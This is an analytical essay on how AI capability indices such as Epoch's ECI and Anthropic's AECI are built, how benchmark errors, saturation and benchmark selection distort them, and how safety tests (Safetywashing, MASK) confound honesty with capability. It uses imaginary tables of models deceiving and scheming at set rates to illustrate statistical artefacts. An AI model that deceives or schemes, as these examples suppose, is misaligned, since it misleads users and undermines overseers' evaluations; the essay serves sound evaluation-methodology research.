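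Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, for example, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out in June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Scores went up but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore matter less to anyone who uses only the order of the models than to anyone who uses the distances between them.

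Benchmark errors can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes ambiguous questions, mismatched labels and formatting errors that cause graders to reject correct answers. FrontierMath isn't unusual in having errors. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* announced that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed. Another four had too little published information for a verdict.

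### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 98%

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with research-level problems that can take a specialist days. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI also reported that the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

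The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, of which 48 counted toward the score. Epoch later corrected 12 of the 50 and removed 7. If no correct solution could match the listed answer to any of those 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the original. This is the extreme case, since a flawed problem can still have the right answer listed.

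Two scores from between these dates fall in the middle of the test's range. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025, solved six problems, or 13%. It also solved six in a separate run, but not all the same ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% by March 2026. It solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of those that Epoch had held back. The test has so few problems that even a gap this large can be luck, and Epoch did not consider it statistically significant.

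These scores allow a rough check of the assumption that a benchmark has one fixed slope. The ECI rose by about 8 points from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, and a slope of about 0.17 would explain the rise from 13% to 38%. The ECI rose by about another 10 points from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra, and the jump to 97.6% requires a slope of about 0.40. If the original test had a 62% ceiling, correcting for it changes the two slopes to 0.22 and 0.31. The errors could therefore explain much of the difference, but even in this extreme case the second slope is about 1.4 times the first. Astra's particular strength in math may account for some of the remaining difference.

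The revised tier has 43 problems, but according to systems-analysis.ru, two of them are public and don't count, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of 41. With a slope of 0.2, one more wrong answer would lower an estimate based on this benchmark alone by 3.6 index points, compared with about half a point in the middle of the range. If Astra had solved all 41, the estimate would have no upper limit.

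### How far the newest scores move

In Epoch AI's September 1, 2026 snapshot of the index, the 90% interval is 5.8 points wide for Claude Opus 5 and 5.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six points is about five months of progress at the frontier.

The intervals are also asymmetric. Sol's extends 3.4 points above its score and 2.3 below, while the interval for LLaMA-7B, a weak model from 2023, extends 7.4 above and 10.4 below. High scores are good evidence that a model isn't weak but poor evidence of how strong it is, and the reverse holds for low scores.

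Intervals usually narrow as more results come in. The table compares the September data with an earlier Epoch AI analysis of models released up to December 2025.

| Model | Earlier ECI | September ECI | Earlier interval width | September interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 151.7 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
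| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

GPT-5.2 went from third among these models to first, though no score moved by more than 2.5 points. Possible reasons include new benchmarks, the additional results Epoch collected on existing benchmarks, and the earlier analysis's inclusion of models from before 2023. Whatever the reason, an index value from a model's first weeks is provisional for the purposes of a safety study. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's analysis and 166 by late October, according to *The Epoch Brief*.

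### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast the best ECI score rises, and both show faster growth in recent years. The earlier estimate fits two connected lines to the scores of frontier models from December 2021 to December 2025, with the point where they meet estimated from the data. The slope rises in April 2024 from 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) to 15.5 (13 to 18), though the break could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

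The September 2026 analysis separates the models by type instead. The frontier rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The two trends overlap in time because GPT-4.5, from February 2025, counts as a model without reasoning. Growth sped up by a factor of 1.9 in the first analysis and 2.3 in the second.

Saturation adds to the critics' objection that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Suppose that capability grew steadily, but errors in the older benchmarks' answer keys capped scores at 90%. The fit would then tend to place the best models of 2023 too close together, while newer tests with fewer errors would show the full gaps between later models. Steady progress would therefore look slow at first and then fast.

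Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. In 95% of the fits, the overall growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, so a few odd benchmarks are unlikely to be producing the growth. The refits don't address the critics' objection, because a random subset has the same mix of old and new benchmarks as the full set.

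Better evidence comes from measures that don't use the index. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of growth curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of math problems and an index built from WeirdML. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted later results best on the first three, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. Critics reply that METR's test suite also combines short tasks with longer ones, so it could have a similar problem where they join. WeirdML is the closest to a clean check because it is a single benchmark, and it showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and it limits models to five attempts without outside tools, a setup developers have seldom trained for.

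The speedup in math and programming is probably real, because several measures agree and developers were training for these skills, where a computer can check the answers. Its size and whether it extends to other kinds of work are much less certain. Epoch notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on these two fields. This uncertainty also affects safety projections that convert index points into dates. At 13 to 18 points a year, the next ten points could take about seven to nine months, and that range doesn't include any doubt about the scale itself.

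### A bend that comes from the horizontal axis

Benchmark ceilings below 100% can make differences between strong models look smaller on the index than they are. The following six imaginary models show the effect on a safety plot.

| True capability | Index value | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140 | 10% |
| 145 | 145 | 15% |
| 150 | 150 | 20% |
| 155 | 153 | 25% |
| 160 | 155 | 30% |
| 165 | 156 | 35% |

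Deception rises by one percentage point for each point of true capability throughout. On the plot, however, it rises by 5 percentage points for a single index point between the last two models, five times as steep as at the start. A researcher might conclude that models begin to deceive much more readily once they pass 155 on the index. A line fitted to the first three models would predict a deception rate of 26% for the last one, but the actual rate is 35%.

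You can't detect this from a correlation coefficient. The Pearson correlation between the index and deception is still 0.97, and the rank correlation is exactly 1. Error bars on the index don't solve the problem either, because Epoch calculates them assuming the curve has the right shape.

The opposite error can occur if the fit overestimates the difficulty of a new benchmark, which can stretch the top of the scale and make a sudden change in behavior look gradual. In both cases, it helps to redraw the plot after the models have been rescored using harder benchmarks. A bend that disappears came from the index, while one that remains is more likely to be real, although a flaw shared by the old and new benchmarks could still cause it.

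### Floors and ceilings on the safety axis

Safety tests saturate too. On one jailbreak test, half the models got a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra's rate on OpenAI's overstepping evaluation is zero, the lowest possible. A successor with half of Astra's remaining tendency to overstep would probably also score zero, so the evaluation would not show the improvement.

Suppose the odds of a model complying with a harmful request fall by the same factor with every 5 index points, and the true compliance rates for six successive models are 27%, 12%, 4.7%, 1.8%, 0.7% and 0.25%. A test with 100 requests would typically record about 27, 12, 5, 2, 1 and 0 compliant responses. Improvement seems to stop after the fourth model, even though the odds keep falling by the same factor.

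A longer test helps only up to a point. If a model produces zero cases in 100 requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Detecting the difference between the fifth and sixth models with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 4,000 requests per model. Plotting log-odds instead of percentages would straighten the trend, but a count of zero has no finite log-odds, so the researcher would need a statistical model to plot the safest AI models.

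Testers can also write harder requests, but they then need to run some older models on the new set, for the same reason that Epoch needs models with results on both old and new benchmarks. Otherwise a higher compliance rate could reflect either a less safe model or a harder test.

When the strongest models score near the limits of both the capability benchmarks and the safety test, two distortions can partly cancel. Compression in the capability index makes the curve of safety score against capability steeper at the top, and a floor or ceiling on the safety test makes it flatter. The points may then fall close to a straight line even though neither score measures those models well.

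## How the choice of benchmarks changes the score

Adding benchmarks on a subject to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives that subject more weight in the score, even though nobody assigns weights to the benchmarks. For example, model P might have coding and math results that correspond to a capability of 160 and other results that correspond to 150, while model Q has the reverse. If all the benchmarks are equally informative, a model's score is roughly the average of the capabilities that its results correspond to. When four of ten benchmarks test coding or math, P scores about 154 and Q about 156. When seven of ten do, P scores about 157 and Q about 153, which reverses their ranking.

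The statistical fit can amplify an imbalance in the choice of benchmarks. It weights each benchmark by how closely its scores follow the capability estimates, which are themselves based on all the benchmarks together. If most of the tests involve coding and math, the estimates mostly track coding and math. A writing test that ranks the models differently then appears noisy, or its fitted curve is nearly flat, so it has little influence on the estimates. The most common kind of test therefore largely determines what "general capability" means, and rarer kinds can count for even less than their share of the benchmarks.

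### What the ECI includes

The number of benchmarks in Epoch AI's index has grown by half in about a year. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports 39 in late 2025, its *Overview* gives 41, and its *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14.

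Eight of the 59 benchmarks are math tests and at least seven are programming tests. Four of the math entries are parts of FrontierMath, which is listed in both its old and corrected versions. If a model has results on both, only the corrected ones count. The 14 developer-reported tests are mostly older language and general knowledge exams that few people still run on new models, so coding and math probably make up a larger share of a recent model's score than of the list.

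In Epoch's earlier principal component analysis of the same kind of data, the first component represents the dimension that the benchmarks share. Six of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in that component were coding or math tests, and those six carried nearly half of the twelve's combined weight.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible, but they don't produce a random sample of everything a model might do. Choosing benchmarks for economic value, for instance, favors the skills that developers are already selling. Epoch AI also suspects that a benchmark can become popular because the top models do badly on it, and the criteria can't prevent that.

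One addition changes how to read an earlier finding. At launch, the ECI did not include METR's time horizon, so it meant something that the two agreed closely. The time horizon is now one of the 59 inputs, and a new comparison between them would partly compare the time horizon with itself. (The list also includes two hacking tests, ExploitBench and Cybench, which matters if the safety measure concerns hacking.)

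### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI, in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing that accompanied the model. Anthropic started from Epoch's code, combined Epoch's public scores, including those of other developers' models, with its own results, and fitted the index to a single table of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch's data, while most of the benchmarks were internal to Anthropic. The fit treats each setting of a model, such as with or without written reasoning, as a separate model, and Anthropic plots the best one.

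AECI values look like ECI values, but Anthropic warns against comparing them directly, because only a few models and evaluations connect the internal half of the table to the public half. The earlier example with models X, Y and Z had the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the connecting models happen to be unusually good at Anthropic's internal tests, the fit will underestimate the difficulty of those tests and give too low a score to any model evaluated mainly on them.

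The opposite error is possible too. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its models' scores. If the older Claude models that connect the two halves had the same advantage, the fit would attribute some of it to easier tests, which would reduce the inflation. If only the newest models had the advantage, it would raise their scores without this correction.

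Anthropic built the AECI to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate and got a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the timeline. The ratio was relatively stable when Anthropic removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. Anthropic still calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could emphasize Mythos Preview's strengths more or less. It used the capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, which it notes is also a selection.

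In the first AECI chart, Anthropic also assigned the value of 130 to the wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant. Two models have that name, and Epoch assigns 130 to the first. Anthropic corrected the error in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Eleven evaluations instead of 25

In May 2026, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches. On the smaller set, Opus 4.8 had an AECI of 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The consultant's follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, notes that all the values on the chart had moved slightly and concludes that Anthropic had rescored every model on the 11 evaluations.

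The post lets readers estimate the size of the shift. Its author had earlier fitted a line relating AECI values to METR's time horizons and used it to predict the horizons of the newest models. Refitting the line to the new AECI values gave lower predictions.

| Model | Predicted horizon, old AECI values | Predicted horizon, new AECI values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours |
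| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours |

Neither model had changed. If the smaller set had raised or lowered all the AECI values by the same amount, or stretched them all by the same factor, the refitted line would have absorbed it and the predictions would have stayed the same. Both predictions fell by 16 to 18%, so the newest models must have moved down relative to the older ones. (The author read the values off a chart, which may explain some of it.)

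A drop of this size is about one AECI point. That is small next to a trend that spans tens of points, but the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is only 1.4 points. Comparing one model's value from the old chart with the other's from the new chart could hide most of the difference between them.

The same predictions show that the two indices have different units. The predicted horizon rises from 15.4 to 33.8 hours over 4.2 AECI points, so it doubles about every 3.7 points. When the ECI launched, a doubling took about 5 ECI points. The levels also differ, since Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* puts that model at 157 on the public index.

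Anthropic has kept changing the number of evaluations since then. It published the values for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in July and later added Mythos 5.1.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

Opus 5 had the highest score to date, but Anthropic considers it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Anthropic refits the whole index for each new report and says the resulting shifts in older scores are well within the error bars.

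Those error bars probably understate how much the choice of benchmarks affects the score. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two subsets share at least 60% of the full list, so the refits vary less than they would with independently chosen benchmarks. For a plain average, the spread across 80% subsets is half the standard error for a fresh sample of benchmarks. If the AECI behaves like an average, the interval for Opus 5 should be closer to 19 points wide than to 9.

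### How well different indices agree

Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order, which limits how much the choice of benchmarks can distort a composite score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks in pairs and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Whole indices agree even more closely. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best model available at the time, and found a median gap of 10.45 points. As a check, it used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These ratings correlated with the ECI at 0.934 over 53 models, which is good evidence of a common ranking because votes and benchmark scores are very different kinds of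 data.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents another index, built by applying item response theory to test results from Artificial Analysis. It correlated with the ECI at 0.95 across 118 model versions. This agreement is less surprising because both indices use the same kind of statistical model and similar tests.

Correlations this high depend on comparing models that differ greatly in capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering a long period will correlate more strongly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Safety researchers often care most about the current frontier, where models are similar in capability.

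An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two indices correlate at 0.934 and the models have a standard deviation of 12 points on each. The part of the second index that the first one can't predict then has a standard deviation of

12 × √(1 − 0.934²) = 4.29 points

Now take a group of models whose standard deviation on the first index is only 4 points. The predictable part of the second index shrinks to 0.934 × 4 = 3.74 points, but the unpredictable part stays at 4.29. The correlation within this group is

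3.74 / √(3.74² + 4.29²) = 0.66

The two indices share 87% of their variance across all the models, but only 43% within the narrower group. The scores of real frontier models can be even closer together. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart gave the five leading models scores of 169, 169, 168, 166 and 166, which have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between the two indices among these models would be about 0.3.

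### When a safety trend can change sign

Two indices can agree well and still give opposite answers about safety. If they correlate at r, and a safety measure correlates with the first index at s, its correlation with the second index can be anywhere in the range

r × s ± √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²))

Suppose deception correlates with the first index at -0.5, so stronger models tend to deceive less. If the two indices correlate at 0.934, deception's correlation with the second index must be between -0.78 and -0.16, which is still negative. If they correlate at 0.66, the range is -0.98 to +0.32, so models that score higher on the second index could deceive more.

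The sign is guaranteed to stay the same only if r² + s² is greater than 1. For r = 0.934, the safety correlation s must be greater than 0.36 in absolute value, and for r = 0.66, greater than 0.75. These thresholds assume the worst case, in which the safety measure is closely related to whatever separates the two indices. That is less of a coincidence than it sounds, given what separates them.

### Claudiness

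In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for structure in benchmark scores beyond general capability. The first principal component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, as you would expect of a general ability. The second component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data, and the rest looked like noise.

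The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model does tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to a video test, a visual physics test and the hardest part of FrontierMath. A colleague of the analyst recognized this as Claude's pattern. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

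Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which for a Claude model may often have been other Claude models. This could exaggerate how much Claude models resemble each other. The models at both ends are also from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may look different today. But the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to prioritize, and Lee's more recent breakdown by subject is consistent with it. That breakdown put Claude Fable 5.1 three points higher on software engineering than overall, and GPT-6 Astra two points lower.

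Epoch describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. One underlying ability may drive performance on every task, so that developers can only raise everything at once. Or models may have many separate abilities, which improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math.

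Whether benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability or several also affects how to interpret plots of safety behavior against a capability index. If one ability drives all the scores, any good selection of benchmarks should measure it, and the choice mostly affects precision. If the abilities are separate, the index partly reflects what developers chose to work on, and a safety trend could reflect those choices too.

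### Indices with more dimensions

The four-axis version of the index estimates separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single axis does. However, its data include human test-takers, whose pattern of strengths is very different from that of AI models, so the improvement doesn't show that four axes are needed to describe AI models alone. The fourth axis is also hard to interpret because nobody has run its most typical tests on frontier models.

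Epoch AI publishes indices for math, software engineering and cybersecurity in addition to its general index. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the math and software engineering indices keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using results in that subject. If a model has a general score of 155 and a math score of 160, it does as well on math as a typical model with a general score of 160.

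This method shows which models are unusually good at a subject, but not whether the subject is advancing faster than others. Suppose all models improved at math twice as fast as at everything else. The general fit would give the math benchmarks steeper slopes. When the second step converted math scores back into capabilities, those slopes would cancel out the faster gains, and math would appear to improve at the same rate as other subjects.

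The cyber index needed more data because the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests. The first version, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, used about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set and refits them all together before estimating cyber scores. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the cyber index and 169 on the general one, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some cyber scores come from only a few tests.

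Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes another set of specialized indices, each for a field such as law, health care or finance. Researchers studying whether models give honest legal advice could plot their results against an index of legal skill instead of a general one.

### Why a developer's dimension distorts safety trends

Developers differ both in the skills they emphasize and in how they train models to behave. Benchmarks that favor one developer raise the capability scores of all its models, so on a plot of safety against capability, that developer's typical safety behavior appears further to the right. In an imaginary set of six models from two developers, A and B, A's models deceive in 10% of scenarios and B's in 20%, whatever their capability.

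| Model | Balanced index | Index with more agent tests | Index with more math and vision tests | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 150 | 153 | 147 | 10% |
| A2 | 155 | 158 | 152 | 10% |
| A3 | 160 | 163 | 157 | 10% |
| B1 | 150 | 147 | 153 | 20% |
| B2 | 155 | 152 | 158 | 20% |
| B3 | 160 | 157 | 163 | 20% |

The correlation between capability and deception is zero on the balanced index. It is -0.59 with more agent tests, which might lead a researcher to report that more capable models are more honest, and +0.59 with more math and vision tests. The three-point shifts are about as large as those in Lee's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Astra.

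This is the worst case from the previous calculation. The difference between the two indices and the difference in deception are both differences between developers. Among models from the same developer, the trend is flat on every index, so comparing those models would expose the problem. That comparison requires several models per developer, and even then capability and safety training may both have changed between releases.

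### Refitting the index on other benchmarks

A more direct check is to recalculate the index without some of its benchmarks and redraw the safety plot. Epoch publishes the ECI's code, which makes this practical. Outsiders can't do the same for the AECI, since most of its benchmarks are internal.

Random subsets of the benchmarks keep roughly the same mix of subjects, so a researcher should instead remove one whole family at a time, such as all the math tests, all the coding tests, or all the developer-reported scores, and refit the trend. One of the refits should also leave out any test that resembles the safety measure. If the trend keeps its sign and roughly its size each time, it does not depend on a single family.

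Removing benchmarks normally makes the slope somewhat shallower, because an index built from fewer benchmarks is noisier, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted line. Suppose deception falls by 1 percentage point per index point with the full index, and by 0.6 without the eight math tests. To check whether the math tests matter more than other benchmarks, the researcher should remove eight other benchmarks at random, many times over. If the decline also shrinks to about 0.6 on average, removing the math tests has no unusual effect. An average near 0.95 would mean that the math tests do matter more. Every refit should cover the same models, because the newest ones have the fewest results and would otherwise be the first to drop out.

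Changing the benchmarks can also change the index's scale. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, were near opposite ends of the Claude dimension. On agent tests alone, the 20-point gap between them might be equivalent to only 16 points of the general index. A refit to those tests would still set that gap at 20 points, which would stretch all other gaps by a quarter. A safety slope of 1 percentage point per index point would then shrink to 0.8, even if the models kept the same relative positions. Measuring the slope per standard deviation of the index avoids this problem, as does using rank correlation.

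Epoch's subject indices are a convenient first look but only a partial version of this check. They use the difficulties and slopes from the general fit, so the full set of benchmarks still affects the scale. A complete refit also re-estimates the difficulties and slopes.

Zhang and colleagues used sales from a large online marketplace to estimate how strongly demand for AI models responds to capability. The estimate was stable when they measured capability with different sets of benchmarks. Their data covered hundreds of model versions from 2024 to 2026, a wide enough range for most indices to agree. A safety trend among a dozen frontier models is much more likely to depend on the choice of benchmarks, because there are fewer models and they are closer in capability.

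## Safety tests that partly measure capability

Changing the benchmarks in a capability index changes only the capability scores. Safety scores can also depend on capability, because many safety tests require knowledge or skill. A weak model may fail to keep a false story consistent, for example, and it can't correct a misconception it shares.

Three imaginary models always give the answer they believe when asked a factual question. When scheming would help them reach a goal and they are able to do it, they scheme 40% of the time.

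| Model | Index | Facts it knows | Schemes it could carry out | Truthfulness score | Scheming rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 145 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| C | 160 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 36% |

As the models become more capable, they seem to become more honest on one plot and more deceptive on the other, although their tendencies are identical throughout.

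### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first systematic check of whether safety tests partly measure capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 open chat models, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande. They used the first principal component of these scores, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as the capability score. When they repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, the first component accounted for 78.3%.

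For each safety benchmark, they oriented the scores so that higher meant safer and calculated the rank correlation with the capability score. To show what counts as a high correlation, they note that SAT and ACT math scores correlate at about 0.8, and that their capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.68 on average among chat models. They call anything below 0.40 low. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

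| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBQ, answer stated in the text | Bias | 0.77 | 0.84 |
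| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE task | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 0.40 | -0.20 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 | -0.32 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | -0.31 | -0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous text | Bias | -0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | -0.67 | -0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | -0.89 | -0.91 |

The highest correlations are mostly on tests with a correct answer. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize wrong conduct, but not whether it avoids it. Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY to study how people could supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, but both are ordinary question-answering tests, and the ECI is partly calculated from GPQA. Tests of what models do under attack or social pressure mostly have low or negative correlations. WMDP is meant to measure dangerous knowledge,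 which stronger models have more of, so its strong negative correlation isn't a flaw.

BBQ, whose questions about people invite stereotyped answers, shows the same contrast within one benchmark. In the ambiguous part, the text doesn't settle the question, so a model has to resist guessing. In the other part, the text states the answer, so a model that reads carefully will get it right. BBQ's creators included that part for comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models and found that their ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

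The individual figures in the table are uncertain. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, so many benchmarks could fall on either side of the cutoff. Some results also differ between versions of the paper. In Ren and colleagues' conference version, which used 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks, the ambiguous part of BBQ has a correlation of 0.29 instead of -0.37. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records power-seeking, has a correlation of 0.46 in one version and -0.46 in the other. The values differ only in sign, which suggests that someone reversed a scale, but it is unclear whether the stronger models sought more power in these games or less.

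### The scoring rule matters too

Calibration is a model's ability to know how likely it is to be right. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. For the answer a model chooses, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

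If a model always states the same confidence, its Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. If its confidence varies, we average both parts over the confidence levels. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A strong model that is right 95% of the time and always claims to be certain is overconfident, but its score is 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05, which is almost five times better because lower scores are better.

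Ren and colleagues found this effect in real models. Among chat models on MMLU, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but the correlation was 0.20 when they used only the calibration part. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on R-Judge, where models judge whether an AI agent acted unsafely. Balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU at 0.71, but the share of harmless cases a model correctly clears correlates at only 0.16.

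### Did the test or the training produce the correlation?

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the findings on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called shash42 raised the main objection to them. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply. A benchmark that measured safety perfectly would then still correlate with capability, and the correlation would describe how developers have trained models so far, not what the benchmark measures. It could also change with their methods. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive.

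The co-author adamk conceded in reply that the correlations imply no causal link and may not hold for future models. adamk sees them as a starting point for judging which safety problems will remain as models improve, and thinks they make the most sense among models trained in the same way, or even from one family. The paper treats a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark likely measures capability, but it also urges researchers to develop training methods that make safety rise with capability. If researchers succeed, even a valid safety benchmark will correlate highly with capability.

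The base models in the table help to separate the two explanations, because they have not had the training in refusal and good conduct that chat models receive. If that training had produced TruthfulQA's correlation, we would expect little correlation among base models, but it is 0.70 there. ETHICS also has 0.70, and BBQ with stated answers has a higher correlation among base models than among chat models. The objection is therefore weak for these three tests. It is much stronger for the MITRE task, where the correlation goes from -0.20 to 0.40. Stronger base models are somewhat more willing to help with cyberattacks, while stronger chat models are more likely to refuse, so later training must account for much of the positive relation. (Base models also differ in their training data, so this comparison doesn't remove every difference in how developers made them.)

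Another approach is to compare results within each model. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at -0.47 with attack success rate and 0.84 with a cultural sensitivity score. If language ability directly improved these results, a model should also do better in the languages it handles unusually well. But after subtracting the average for each model and each language, the correlations were only -0.03 and 0.23. Similarly, the models were on average only 1.5 percentage points less accurate in Spanish than in English, but attacks succeeded 14 points more often. This is good evidence against a simple effect of language ability, but weaker evidence about general capability, because subtracting each model's average also removes most of the difference between strong and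 weak models.

A third possible explanation is that greater understanding actually makes a model behave better, in which case a valid safety test could still correlate highly with capability. To check this, researchers need to measure what a model knows separately from what it does with that knowledge.

### MASK: honesty apart from knowledge

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to state a falsehood without directly telling it to lie. It might have to write a press statement or continue a draft that already contains false claims.

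The researchers then ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. Another language model identifies the answer given in each response, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief to judge honesty, and the belief with the truth to judge accuracy. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore honest but inaccurate, while on TruthfulQA it would lose the point.

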